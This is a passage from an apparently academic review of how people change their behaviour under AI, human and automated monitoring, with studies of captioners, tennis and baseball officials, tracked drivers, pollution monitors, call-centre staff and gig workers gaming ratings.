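Almog and colleagues gave people over an hour of real work, whereas applicants can call themselves analytical with almost no effort. In November 2024, 208 Americans on Prolific wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. The researchers randomly assigned either ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, or a graduate student to grade each participant's captions for bonuses. Participants knew only about their own grader. They also knew that the grade would depend on how interesting, effortful and accurate the captions were. Everyone received $8, plus $1 for each caption ranked in the top 30 per cent for its picture.

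The bonus depended on rank so that beliefs about a generous grader would not matter. Suppose that

grade = quality + leniency + error

where leniency is the same for every caption that a grader marks. If the bonus went to all captions above a fixed grade, participants who expected ChatGPT to be generous could put in less effort. When the bonus depends on rank, leniency raises all the grades equally and leaves their order unchanged, so participants gain nothing by slacking. The error term does not cancel out in the same way. Anyone who thought that ChatGPT could not tell a good caption from a mediocre one would still have less reason to take care. Participants could also still guess at what each grader would like.

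Captions written for ChatGPT were longer than those written for a human, with an average of 251 characters compared with 229, but people spent less time on each, 85 seconds compared with 94. They also pasted text into 20.1 per cent of the captions for ChatGPT, compared with 10.4 per cent of those for a human. Pasting is a sign that somebody used an outside tool, possibly a chatbot, which also matters to anyone who wants to train AI on human writing. It explains the difference in time, which disappears once the analysis allows for pasting, but not the difference in length.

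The evidence on pasting is weaker than the reported significance level (p < 0.0001) suggests. That figure appears to come from treating each caption as a separate observation, although 20 captions by one habitual paster mostly reflect the same habit. Only 26 of the 208 participants pasted text in 18 or more of the 20 rounds, and they account for about three quarters of all the pasted captions. Ten more such people in the ChatGPT group would be enough to produce the whole difference, and chance alone would split 26 people at least as unevenly as 18 to 8 about one time in thirteen.

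Both kinds of grader marked every caption out of 9, whichever grader the participant expected. The last column below is calculated from the two groups' average lengths and the points that longer captions earned.

| Who graded | Captions written for ChatGPT | Captions written for a human | Difference at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.05 | 6.32 | −0.38 |
| Graduate students | 5.07 | 4.97 | −0.12 |

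Both graders gave lower scores to captions written for ChatGPT than to other captions of the same length. Almog and colleagues estimate the difference at 12 to 21 per cent of a standard deviation, depending on the grader and the instructions. But participants decided how much to write after they knew who would grade them, so length is part of their response. Without adjusting for length, the graduate students slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, mainly because they liked the pasted ones. The lower scores at a given length are a concern for a client with limited space for each caption, but may not be for one who simply wants detailed captions.

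Almog and colleagues suggest that people who wrote for a human grader expected the grader to prefer short, polished writing. If so, they were wrong about length, because an extra 100 characters earned about one more point from the graduate students who graded the work and only half a point from ChatGPT. Participants may also have cared about more than the bonus. Those with a human grader said that a high score made them happier (4.41 compared with 4.09 on a five-point scale), which could be why they took more care over each line.

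Schlund and Zitek, by contrast, found that people produced less under AI surveillance. Their four experiments, published in 2024, compared algorithmic with human surveillance. People under algorithmic surveillance generally felt they had less autonomy, complained more and were more inclined to resist. They also performed worse when the task was to generate ideas. People objected less when the software was meant to help them develop rather than to evaluate them. The two sets of results may differ because Schlund and Zitek's participants were watched while they worked, whereas the captioners handed in finished work and could earn a bonus for it.

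### When a human can see the use of AI

People also adapt to a human who can see how much they rely on AI. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers through Upwork in July 2025 to categorise images. They gave an initial answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An HR specialist would rate the workers, and the firm would use her ratings to invite 30 per cent of them back at double the pay. Some workers knew that she would see only how accurate their final answers were, while others knew that she would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI.

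The workers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched to its answer in 26.2 per cent of cases, compared with 30.5 per cent in the other group. Their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. They spent two seconds longer on their initial answers, but those answers were no better. The workers were also no better at choosing which recommendations to follow.

This is a different failure from gaming, because the measured outcome was close to the target. The firm wanted accuracy, and the specialist could see it. Accuracy fell because the specialist could also see a second figure, and workers worried about what it would suggest. They worried even though they knew the specialist had instructions to look for people who would be accurate on the same task with the same AI. In a third group, workers also learned that the firm had vouched to the specialist for their good record on the platform, and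 this made no difference.

The workers had reason to worry about how accepting recommendations would look. Almog later had some of them rate one another, and paid them according to how accurate their eventual partner was. They marked a worker down slightly more for accepting three extra recommendations than for giving one wrong answer. The captioning results fit this pattern. People who wrote for a human pasted half as often, perhaps because they thought she would disapprove of help from a chatbot.

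### What each design compares

Few of the experiments compare AI with both a human assessor and no monitoring. An employer who replaces a human assessor with software needs the first comparison, while one who has never monitored anyone and now installs software needs the second.

| Experiment | What varied | AI compared with a human? | Watching compared with none? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoycheff | Whether a privacy policy mentioned cookies or moderation | No | Only a reminder of it |
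| Festic and colleagues | Whether news items mentioned tracking | No | Only a reminder of it |
| Goergen and colleagues, Study 3 | An AI assessor, a human one or none | Yes | Yes |
| Goergen and colleagues, other experiments | The kind of assessor | Yes | No |
| Almog and colleagues | The kind of grader | Yes | No |
| Almog | How much a human could see | No | Only for the use of AI |

Without a group that nobody watches, an experiment may not show which grader changed people's behaviour. The captions written for ChatGPT were worse at a given length than those written for a human. The prospect of an AI grader may have made people careless, or they may have written for ChatGPT exactly as they would have for nobody and tried harder for the human. If the AI made them careless, an employer should hesitate to let an AI grade work that nobody has graded before. If the human made them try harder,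 having an AI grade that work would do no harm, and quality would fall only where the AI replaced a human grader.

In Study 3, scores on the analytical scale differed by 0.25 points between AI and human assessment, and by 0.43 points between AI assessment and no assessment. Without the group that was not assessed, a researcher would have missed the part of the distortion that AI and human assessment have in common.

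Even a well-controlled comparison between an AI and a human changes several things at once. People told that an AI will judge them may think that it values different qualities, makes different mistakes, cannot be embarrassed on their behalf or will never tell their colleagues. Studies 5a and 5b are valuable because they vary one of these beliefs and keep the assessor the same. The captioning experiment rules out only beliefs about leniency as an explanation.

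### Low stakes and self-reports

Several of these studies rely on what people say they would do, but people are not always frank about how they work. After the captioning task, Almog and colleagues asked the 208 participants whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, and 13 admitted it. They then offered $1 to anyone who correctly predicted whether detection software would flag one of their captions as AI-written. Of the 26 participants who had pasted the most, only half were among the 29 who predicted that it would.

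Warning people that AI will check their work may do very little if the warning mentions no penalty. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and told about half of them that an AI detector would scan the result, without mentioning a penalty. Both groups handed in almost exactly what the chatbot had written. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy of the chatbot's text, the warned writers averaged 0.95 and the others 0.98. With so few writers, the study could have missed a real effect, and Tabach assigned them to the two groups alternately rather than at random.

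Tabach contrasts this with research on plagiarism, where students know what to avoid and may face punishment. Among successive cohorts of medical students, plagiarism fell from 21 to 2 per cent after their school introduced detection software together with penalties. At the University of Botswana, warning students about the software reduced plagiarism only from 20.5 to 16.2 per cent. The two universities differ in many other ways, but these results are consistent with penalties mattering more than the software.

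The model of strategic classification predicts that people adapt more when the stakes are higher, so they should adapt more for a job than for a place in a research pool. The gap between how they behave for AI and human assessors would not necessarily grow, because job applicants would also try harder to impress a human and would have more reason to find out what the AI rewards before guessing.

### Whether the effects last

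None of these experiments follows people while they learn how an AI judges them. The graduate students took days to grade the captions, so participants could hardly have learned from their marks. In most of the Goergen studies, participants gave one answer, or two answers a few days apart.

Festic and colleagues followed people for longer. Comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points over their 19 rounds, which is more than the 0.17 points by which an article about tracking lowered it. The rise covers rounds with and without such articles, so it does not show that the chilling effect faded. People may have grown used to the study.

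Goergen and colleagues tested whether the AI assessment effect is weaker among people who know more about AI, as it should be if it comes only from inexperience. In their representative sample, they found no significant difference by AI literacy, by how often people used AI or by how well they thought they understood it. Only age reached significance, with a stronger effect among younger people, but they tested more than a dozen characteristics, so one such result could easily be chance. General knowledge of AI may not matter here, because an applicant can understand language models well and still not know what a particular employer's software rewards.

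Participants' beliefs about AI may also be out of date. Those in the captioning experiment had in mind the ChatGPT of November 2024, and Goergen and colleagues published their studies in June 2025. People who have since discussed their feelings with a chatbot may no longer assume that AI cares only about logic. If so, the shift towards analytical answers could disappear even if people adapt as much as before.

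In Study 5b, after a single prompt that the algorithm might value intuition, participants presented themselves as more intuitive than people who expected a human assessor did. This suggests that applicants who learn what a system scores will replace their mistaken adjustments with ones that raise their scores further. If they change only how they describe themselves, their answers will become less informative as they learn.

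## Field studies with an independent record

In a few field studies, a second instrument recorded what people did, whether or not anyone used it to judge them. Researchers could compare the watcher's record with this second one, whereas an employer who reads that an applicant is "strongly analytical" has nothing to compare the answer with. In the equation M = T + G, the watcher's record gives M and the second record gives something close to T, so the researchers could estimate how much of a change in the score was real. The people in these studies were also doing their ordinary jobs or driving their own cars, with more at stake than a few dollars.

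Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, explains that such studies are rare because usually nobody measures behaviour while the monitoring is off, and because monitoring seldom happens at random. If inspectors visit a factory because they suspect a leak, comparing days with and without an inspection mixes the effect of the visit with the effect of the leak.

### Tennis officials under Hawk-Eye

In March 2006, professional tennis began to let players challenge line calls. Hawk-Eye, a system that reconstructs the ball's path from six to ten cameras, shows on a large screen where the ball landed, and its call replaces the official's. Some tournaments had been recording ball positions with Hawk-Eye before players could challenge, so Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026, *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*) could judge officials by the same standard with and without review. They had 698 men's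 matches, 109 from before the challenges and 589 from after. Two of the researchers also ran the captioning experiment.

The Hawk-Eye data give the position of each bounce and the winner of each point, but not the officials' calls, so the researchers had to deduce them. If a player hit the ball out and still won the point, the officials must have called it in. If every ball in a rally landed in and the last player to hit the ball lost the point, an official must have called that shot out. Separate records of the challenges showed which calls Hawk-Eye had reversed. The researchers checked 144 challenges against video and found that they had matched 136 to the right point.

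Before review was introduced, officials wrongly called "in" about 25 per cent of the balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, after adjusting for speed, score and type of match. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 points lower. Officials had shifted their threshold towards calling balls "in", and did so for 49.0 per cent of the balls within 20 mm of the line, compared with 42.8 per cent before.

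The fall of 4.1 points could easily be chance (p = 0.256). Comparing the two sides of the line gives stronger evidence of a shift. The change just outside the line exceeds the average change in the first 40 mm inside it by 14.5 points (p = 0.034). Limiting the comparison to the six tournaments with data from both periods makes it fairer but leaves much less data, and the difference is then 10.2 points and no longer significant.

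The tennis data don't show that people generally take less care when a machine can correct them. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, officials' error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, which is within the range of chance. The results differed by stroke. In rallies, where the ball travels at about 83 km/h, the error rate fell by 2.3 percentage points, though this is only weakly significant. On serves, which average 150 km/h, it did not change overall, but it rose by 7.3 percentage points for balls landing within 20 mm of the line. Taking more care may help officials judge slower balls but do little when they can barely see the ball.

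### Why one reversal costs more than the other

If an official calls a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows that it was out, the challenger normally wins the point. A mistaken "out" call is harder to resolve because it has already stopped play. The chair umpire must judge whether the player could have returned the ball, then award the point or order a replay, and either decision may start another argument. Almog and his co-authors think officials called more balls in to avoid these situations.

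Judging by their figures, officials seem to have cared more about the kind of reversal than the number. Players obtained a reversal for 33.8 per cent of mistaken "in" calls and only 21.6 per cent of mistaken "out" calls, so an official who was unsure about a ball and just wanted to avoid being overruled should have called it "out". Officials instead shifted towards calling balls "in".

During a match, officials also became less likely to repeat the same kind of mistake on close balls after a reversal. Each extra reversal of an "out" call moved later calls by 8.9 points more than a reversal of an "in" call did. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide because players decide when to challenge, but the effect is in the same direction.

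Officials may also have learned from the review results shown on screen. Before review was introduced, they made more mistaken "out" calls than mistaken "in" calls. Afterwards the two were almost equal, as if officials had noticed a bias and corrected it. Almog and colleagues cannot rule this out. However, learning should have made officials more accurate on close calls, but they became less accurate on close serves.

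### What review is worth

Officials will call differently once they have Hawk-Eye. A tournament thinking of buying it would miss this change if it used its officials' existing mistakes to work out how many the system would correct. The table shows unadjusted mistakes per 100 balls landing within 100 mm of the line.

| Mistake | Without review | With review, before correction | With review, after correction |
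|---|---|---|---|
| "In" for a ball that was out | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| "Out" for a ball that was in | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

For each kind of mistake, write E⁰ for the share of calls that officials get wrong without review, E¹ for the share they get wrong at first with it, η for the fraction of those mistakes that review corrects, and w for the loss from a mistake that remains. If correcting a call costs nothing, the saving per call is

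Σ w η E⁰

when officials go on calling as before, and

Σ w [E⁰ − (1 − η)E¹]

when they respond, where Σ adds up the two kinds of mistake. If both kinds are equally harmful, the first formula predicts 3.7 fewer mistakes per 100 calls. The second gives 4.9, so the tournament could justify spending about 32 per cent more on the system than it thought.

The result reverses if a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, because officials now make more mistaken "in" calls. Hawk-Eye cost up to $50,000 per court per week in 2007, or $80 per close call if each court had 625 a week. Suppose a mistaken "out" call costs the tournament $400 and a mistaken "in" call $4,000. The tournament would buy the system based on the first formula, which gives a saving of about $83 per call, but it should not, because the second formula gives about $74, which is less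 than the system costs. A tenfold difference is far-fetched for tennis, but the harms of a missed tumour and a false alarm can differ by at least that much.

### Baseball's ball-strike challenges

In baseball, when the batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it missed. Since the start of the 2026 season, Major League Baseball has let the batter, pitcher or catcher appeal the call to an automated system. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the original call was right.

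Blum (2026) reported in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* that the automated ball-strike system overturned 54 per cent of challenged calls in its first season, and that catchers were far more successful than batters. The percentage is a poor measure of the umpires' accuracy, because players choose which calls to challenge. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a game in which Starling Marte took a third strike that ended the first inning with two runners on base. Public tracking data put the pitch outside the zone, but he did not challenge, so a log of challenges would omit the mistake.

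Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, avoided this problem by using tracking data for 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to August 2026, including the ones nobody challenged. They estimated where umpires switched from calling balls to calling strikes, and how sharp the switch was. In 2026 the boundary moved inwards, towards the automated zone, by more than the previous eleven seasons would have predicted. The sharpness of the switch stayed on trend, so umpires showed no extra gain in how precisely they judged pitches near the boundary.

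As in tennis, one kind of mistake fell much more than the other. In an average season before 2026, umpires called strikes on 41.9 per cent of four-seam fastballs just outside the zone. In 2026, they called strikes on 25.0 per cent. The rate of mistaken balls stayed at about 15 per cent. For changeups, a slower pitch, mistaken strikes fell from 40.8 to 20.2 per cent, but mistaken balls rose from 13.3 to 18.1 per cent. Part of the fall in mistaken strikes continues an improvement that began years before the challenges.

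Before 2026, umpires also favoured established players. Batters who had often been All-Stars faced a smaller strike zone, and All-Star pitchers tended to get a larger one. Both gaps narrowed in 2026, more clearly for batters. Umpires still enlarged the zone when the batter was one ball away from a walk with no strikes against him, and shrank it when he was one strike away from being out with no balls.

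After the system overturned a call, umpires moved that edge of their strike zone in the direction of the correction. Lee and colleagues could no longer detect the change by the start of the umpires' next game, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small one. The shift across the season may therefore come more from the constant threat of review than from individual corrections. Almog and colleagues mention another 2026 study, by Michopoulos and co-authors, which found that umpires can shift their threshold within a game when the pressure from challenges is lopsided.

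It is less clear that the challenges caused the season's change. Every umpire came under the system at once, so there was no comparison group, and the league introduced a new definition of the strike zone at the same time. The rulebook zone is a three-dimensional space above the plate, while the automated zone is a flat rectangle, 17 inches wide, that runs from 27 to 53.5 per cent of the batter's height. *Inside Baseball* (2026) calls the choice of zone a major hurdle in years of trials. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the new definition, but umpires may still have been trying to learn it, as they would have even if players could not challenge their calls.

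### Drivers tracked by insurers

Drivers have months to change their habits, unlike officials, who make each call in an instant. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a tracking programme run by a large American car insurer, using data on more than a million customers from 2012 to 2016. Drivers who volunteered agreed to be tracked briefly in return for a possible discount on later premiums. The researchers could judge the effect of tracking by insurance claims, which cost the company money regardless of a driver's tracker score.

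*Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that drivers who signed up to be tracked by their insurer made 30 per cent fewer claims during the tracking than afterwards. They were still safer than other customers after it ended. The programme therefore changed how people drove and also attracted people who already drove well. An insurer that compared tracked with untracked drivers would confuse the two effects.

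A hypothetical example shows how to separate them. The only number it takes from the study is the 30 per cent difference.

| Claims per 100 drivers | During the tracking period | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who signed up | 7 | 10 |
| Drivers who did not | 12 | 12 |

During the tracking period, drivers who signed up make five fewer claims than those who did not. When the tracking stops, their claims rise by three, which reflects the change in behaviour. The remaining difference of two is due to selection. The claims of drivers who did not sign up also matter after tracking stops, because if they had risen by three too, a hard winter might have caused both increases.

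This method treats the later period as normal driving. If tracking leaves people with lasting good habits, the true effect is larger than 30 per cent. If some of them paid for small repairs themselves to protect the discount, claims fell by more than accidents did. The estimate also comes from volunteers, who expected to do well, and may not apply to drivers whose insurer requires tracking.

The improvement makes it harder for the insurer to predict claims. In the example, a company that used the seven claims as its forecast would face ten, or 43 per cent more. It can still use the score to rank drivers if they all improve by about the same proportion, but not if the worst drivers improve most during the few months of monitoring. Jin and Vasserman studied how far the programme encouraged safer driving and how far it let the insurer price risk more accurately. In their model, the programme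 produces large gains in profit and welfare, but customers' reluctance to sign up limits them.

Tracking is now more common and can last longer. The consumer guide *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy* describes insurers that use the car itself or a phone app to track how, when and where people drive, and that may cut premiums by as much as 30 or 40 per cent. If the tracking never stops, more of the improvement in driving should last, unless people get used to the app and forget about it.

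### The days and places between measurements

Zou's study of American air pollution shows especially clearly what happens when people know the monitoring schedule, though it involves no AI. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure particulate pollution (fine dust and soot) on only one day in six, and publishes the dates a year ahead. Counties that break the limits face costly restrictions on industry and may lose federal money for roads. Few other things should follow a six-day cycle, so any such cycle in pollution is probably a response to the monitoring schedule.

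For the other five days, Zou used a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10.30 each morning. From 2001 to 2013, it recorded 1.6 per cent less particulate pollution around these sites on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, a gap about as large as the average difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution did not differ among the unmonitored days. The gap disappeared where the EPA retired a monitor, and there was none around sites that measured every day.

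The average is small because most places had little reason to respond. The gap was over 7 per cent in counties where recent pollution had come close to the limit, and almost zero where the air had been good. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. On days when the monitors were running, those in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning, which asks residents to pollute less.

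Zou found that polluters reduced pollution on monitored days without adding to it on others. They were therefore not just postponing dirty work to the next day, which would have been displacement. Overall pollution fell, but by far less than the monitors recorded. If a city cuts pollution by six units on the one monitored day in six and does nothing on the other five, the monitor records a fall of six units, while the average over all six days falls by one. In the terms used earlier, one unit of the recorded fall is improvement and five are gaming.

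Some monitors also miss days when they should be running. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, compared the missed days with local governments' own pollution alerts. One monitor in Jersey City, which was suspected of having been shut down deliberately during a traffic jam in 2013, took 33 per cent fewer samples on alert days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Leaving polluted days out of the record can make the air look cleaner without anyone polluting less, even for a day.

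Fixed speed cameras leave stretches of road unmonitored, rather than periods of time. On motorways in Flanders, De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues (2014) found that drivers slowed down at fixed cameras while speeds before and after them hardly changed, a pattern known as the kangaroo effect. In *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?* (2017), the economist Cheng Keat Tang found fewer collisions near British cameras, a benefit that faded with distance, and suggestive evidence of more collisions further away. Speeding is displaced when drivers go faster elsewhere to make up the time they lost at the camera. If they only return to their old speed, there is no displacement, and slowing down at the camera still prevents accidents if the camera is at a dangerous bend. Cameras that measure average speed between two points give drivers less opportunity for either response.

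### Audits at a call centre

Polluters can see from a published calendar when the EPA is measuring, but most employees have to guess how often their employer checks. Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, tested how much that guess affects employees' behaviour at a telephone fundraising company. Callers earned more when they recorded more pledges, so they had an incentive to record pledges that people had not clearly made. The company checked by calling back some of the people recorded as donors. It varied how many of the false pledges it told callers about, which made the checking seem more or less frequent, while its own calls continued to reveal what the callers were doing.

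Many callers cheated more when the audits seemed to become rarer, as a simple calculation of risk would predict. But a substantial proportion did not respond at all, and whether callers responded was related to how well they thought the company treated them. An employer who judges its staff by the average response would therefore misjudge both groups and check some people who never needed it.

Checking one part of a job can also affect the rest. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored only their mistakes. Monitoring improved the work only when the penalties were harsh. It made students much less punctual under both harsh and mild penalties, but did not affect theft; about 10 per cent of students stole overall. The multitask model could explain the lateness under harsh penalties if students shifted effort towards avoiding mistakes.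 Students were also late under mild penalties, which did not improve their work, and this fits Frey's idea that monitoring offends people.

*The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* covers more than 6,500 calls to donors by over 80 workers. Paying workers according to how they ranked against their colleagues made them more productive than a fixed wage did, but it also led to considerable cheating and sabotage among them. The productivity figures alone would have made the scheme look like a success.

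### What decides between improvement and gaming

| Case | What the independent record shows | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis officials | More mistaken "in" calls, fewer mistaken "out" calls | A shift between errors, with perhaps some improvement in rallies |
| Baseball umpires | Boundary closer to the automated zone | Improvement if that zone is the target, with more mistaken balls on changeups |
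| Tracked drivers | 30 per cent fewer claims than after tracking | Improvement that fades at least partly |
| Air pollution | Cleaner air on monitored days only | Mostly gaming |
| Pollution monitors | Fewer samples on alert days | Gaming |
| Drivers near speed cameras | Lower speeds at the camera | Local improvement, possibly some displacement |
| Call-centre staff | More false pledges when audits seem rarer | Gaming of the bonus, which audits restrain |

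Whether monitoring is continuous explains much of the difference. People can limit good behaviour to monitored hours only if they know when those hours are, and the pollution gap did not appear at sites that measured every day. Daily measurement cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for measuring one day in six. Monitoring extra hours with software usually costs far less.

Constant monitoring does not help if the measure is poor. The tracked drivers made fewer claims, so whatever they did to score well on the tracker must also have made them safer, or at least less likely to claim. The fundraisers' bonus depended on pledges they recorded themselves, and writing down a false pledge took less effort than persuading a donor. As in strategic classification, people take the easier route to a better score, so the employer has to make sure that doing the work it wants is easier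 than faking the result.

Tennis had almost complete coverage and a measure accurate to a few millimetres, yet officials still made more of one mistake, which was calling balls in when they were out. If Almog and his co-authors are right, this happened because the rules made the opposite mistake more unpleasant for officials. More accurate cameras would not change that, but different rules might. If a successful challenge to an "out" call always led to a replay, the chair umpire would have no argument to settle, and officials should call fewer close balls in. A tournament could try the rule on some courts and not on others, with Hawk-Eye recording every ball on both.

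## Gig workers and monitored employees

On ride-hailing, delivery and freelancing platforms, the software that records the work also helps to decide who gets the next job, what it pays and whether workers keep their accounts. Using software to assign, price, rate and discipline work is called algorithmic management. Because their income depends on the numbers the software records, workers have good reason to learn what changes those numbers.

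*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of research, describes six ways employers use algorithms to control workers. They restrict what workers can see and do, recommend a course of action, record what happens, rate it, replace workers who fall short and reward those who comply. Ride-hailing companies use all six, often within one shift.

### How a ride-hailing app manages its drivers

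For *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, Rosenblat and Stark (2016) followed five online forums for Uber drivers from December 2014 to September 2015 and interviewed seven drivers. Uber has changed its rates and rules many times since, so the figures here show how such a system works rather than what drivers face today.

A driver who wants work opens the app, which reports the car's location. When a passenger requests a ride, the software picks a driver. According to *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* (Cameron and Rahman, 2022), the software at the company studied based this choice on distance, vehicle type, the driver's rating, and how often the driver had turned down or cancelled requests.

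An Uber driver then had about 15 seconds to accept a request, without knowing the destination or the fare. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5. Uber kept a $1 fee and at least 20 per cent of the rest, which left the driver at most $3.20 before petrol. One driver in North Carolina complained of driving 15 minutes to take somebody half a mile. Uber had a legitimate reason to hide the destination, since drivers who can see it may refuse to go to poor neighbourhoods. Uber also expected drivers to accept 80 or 90 per cent of requests and, in San Francisco, to cancel no more than about 5 per cent.

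Uber set the basic rates and temporarily raised them where demand was high, which it called surge pricing. Drivers saw the surge on a coloured map. The surge rate depended on the passenger's location, so a driver who had gone to an area paying 3.5 times the normal rate might receive a request from the next area at 1.5 times. Sometimes so many drivers arrived that the surge disappeared, which meant the prediction had changed its own data. Uber also guaranteed some drivers a minimum hourly income, typically if they accepted 90 per cent of requests, completed a trip every hour, stayed online for 50 minutes of each hour and kept a high rating.

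After each trip, the passenger gave the driver one to five stars. Uber averaged the last 500 ratings, and a driver needed about 4.6 to stay on the platform. Rosenblat and Stark were struck by how much drivers cared about any drop, since a single one-star rating in place of a five lowers an average of 500 by only 0.008. But some drivers received notices of "deactivation" (suspension or permanent removal) because of poor ratings on their last 25 or 50 trips, and over 25 trips the same one-star rating lowers the average by 0.16.

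| Stage | What drivers saw | What they did not see |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A countdown of about 15 seconds | The destination and the fare |
| Surge pricing | A map of areas with higher fares | Whether the next passenger would pay the higher fare |
| Hourly guarantee | The conditions | How Uber chose which drivers to invite |
| Rating | Their average | Which passenger had given which rating |
| Deactivation | A notice, or an app that no longer opened | Often, the complaint behind it |

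A driver whom Cameron and Rahman call Albert found one morning that he could not open the app. He had to visit the company's support centre to learn that a passenger had accused him of falling asleep at the wheel and had received a refund. Albert denied falling asleep. Some drivers keep their own records for such disputes. Uber halved one Texan's pay for a trip after the passenger complained about the route, then restored it when he sent dashcam footage of the passenger giving him turn-by-turn directions.

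### What workers do about it

*Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) used forum posts and interviews with Uber drivers to identify how drivers regain some autonomy. They did so by guessing how the system worked, resisting it, switching, and gaming it. *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms* (Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2021) added interviews with Uber executives and engineers, and distinguished between using algorithms to match workers with customers and using them to control workers. The two uses can interfere with each other. A good match requires the driver's location, but once location also affects pay, some drivers have a reason to make it misleading.

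Cameron and Rahman studied two large platforms, which they call "RideHail" and "FindWork". Cameron drove for RideHail, took rides as a passenger and interviewed 63 drivers. Rahman registered as both a freelancer and a client on FindWork, where clients hire people for jobs such as software development and design. He interviewed 59 freelancers and 18 clients and read the messages from 200 projects. On both platforms, workers had the most freedom before a job began, when the customer could not yet rate them, and the least after it ended.

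Before a trip, RideHail drivers phoned passengers, supposedly to confirm the pick-up point, and asked where they were going. A driver who disliked the answer might invent an excuse and persuade the passenger to cancel. The software then attributed the cancellation to the passenger, who might also have to pay a fee. Drivers also used the call to judge the passenger's temper and avoided anyone they thought likely to leave a bad rating. On FindWork, one freelancer would not start a project without a promise of five stars, and another bid very low in exchange for the same promise.

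Some freelancers split a job into several contracts once it was under way, because each contract produced its own rating. Suppose a freelancer has four ratings, three of 5 and one of 3, which average 4.5. If one of the good jobs had been split into three contracts, the freelancer would have five ratings of 5 and one of 3, averaging 4.67 for the same work. A platform can prevent this increase by weighting each rating by contract value, but the profile will still show more satisfied clients than the freelancer has had.

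Workers also ended jobs early to avoid a rating. A driver who expected a bad rating might cancel just before the destination, losing part of the fare and the company's insurance cover for the rest of the trip. One freelancer gave up the pay for 20 hours' work because clients who paid nothing could not leave a rating.

In one case from the messages, the rating barely reflected the client's opinion. A freelancer failed to finish a phone app, and the client, who was "very unhappy", promised him a bad rating. He offered to refund eight hours' pay. She realised she could still use part of his code, but he withheld it until she had rated him, and she gave him five stars.

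Other tactics affect the record of where workers are and when they are available. Cameron and Rahman cite drivers who qualified for guaranteed hourly pay by parking where the app could detect them but passengers were scarce, and Amazon delivery drivers who hung phones in trees near a distribution centre so that the software would record them as closest. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together for a minute or two, so that the software would register a shortage and raise the fare.

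| Tactic | Effect on the record | What the record no longer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the customer to cancel | The worker's acceptance and cancellation rates stay good | How many jobs the worker turned down |
| Waiting where there are few customers | Active hours rise | How long the worker was really available |
| Leaving a phone near the depot | The recorded location changes | Where the worker is |
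| Logging off together | The number of available drivers falls | How many drivers are ready to work |
| Bargaining for good ratings | The average rating rises | How satisfied customers were |
| Ending a job before the rating | The bad rating never appears | The jobs that went worst |
| Moving a client off the platform | Recorded jobs and earnings fall | How much the worker does |

Not all of this behaviour makes the record less accurate. Workers told Cameron and Rahman that ratings were arbitrary and that customers weren't held accountable for them. If a driver avoids a one-star rating from a passenger who is angry about the traffic, the driver's average may reflect their driving more accurately, but if the passenger was angry because the driver ran a red light, the average becomes less accurate. The platform can't distinguish these cases from its ratings, because the rating is missing in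 both.

Interviews are good at uncovering why drivers cancel trips, which trip logs don't show, but they are a poor guide to how common each reason is. Rosenblat and Stark warn that people who post on forums may hold stronger opinions than other drivers or may have gone there because they were in trouble. Cameron met about half her drivers through rides and recruited the others through advertisements, Facebook groups and acquaintances, so her sample was varied but not representative. FindWork, however, chose the 200 projects at random, so their messages could support a rough count of how often freelancers bargained over ratings in writing.

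Interviews also show what workers believe about the software, though these beliefs may be wrong. Some RideHail drivers who expected a bad rating from a passenger quickly gave the passenger a bad rating, thinking the company would then disregard both. They had no direct knowledge of how the system treated such pairs. If they were mistaken, they harmed the passenger's rating and gained nothing.

### How five stars lost their meaning

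Ratings can lose their value even if no worker bargains for them. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) analysed ratings from a large online marketplace for freelance work. The average rating clients gave freelancers rose from 3.74 out of 5 at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33 to 85 per cent. If scores are independent, a client comparing two freelancers on one randomly chosen job each would have found both scores perfect 11 per cent of the time at the start and 72 per cent at the end.

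The freelancers may have improved. Filippas and colleagues needed to find out how much of the rise in the score (ΔM in the earlier equation) was a real increase in clients' satisfaction (ΔT). They had two other measures of satisfaction for the same contracts.

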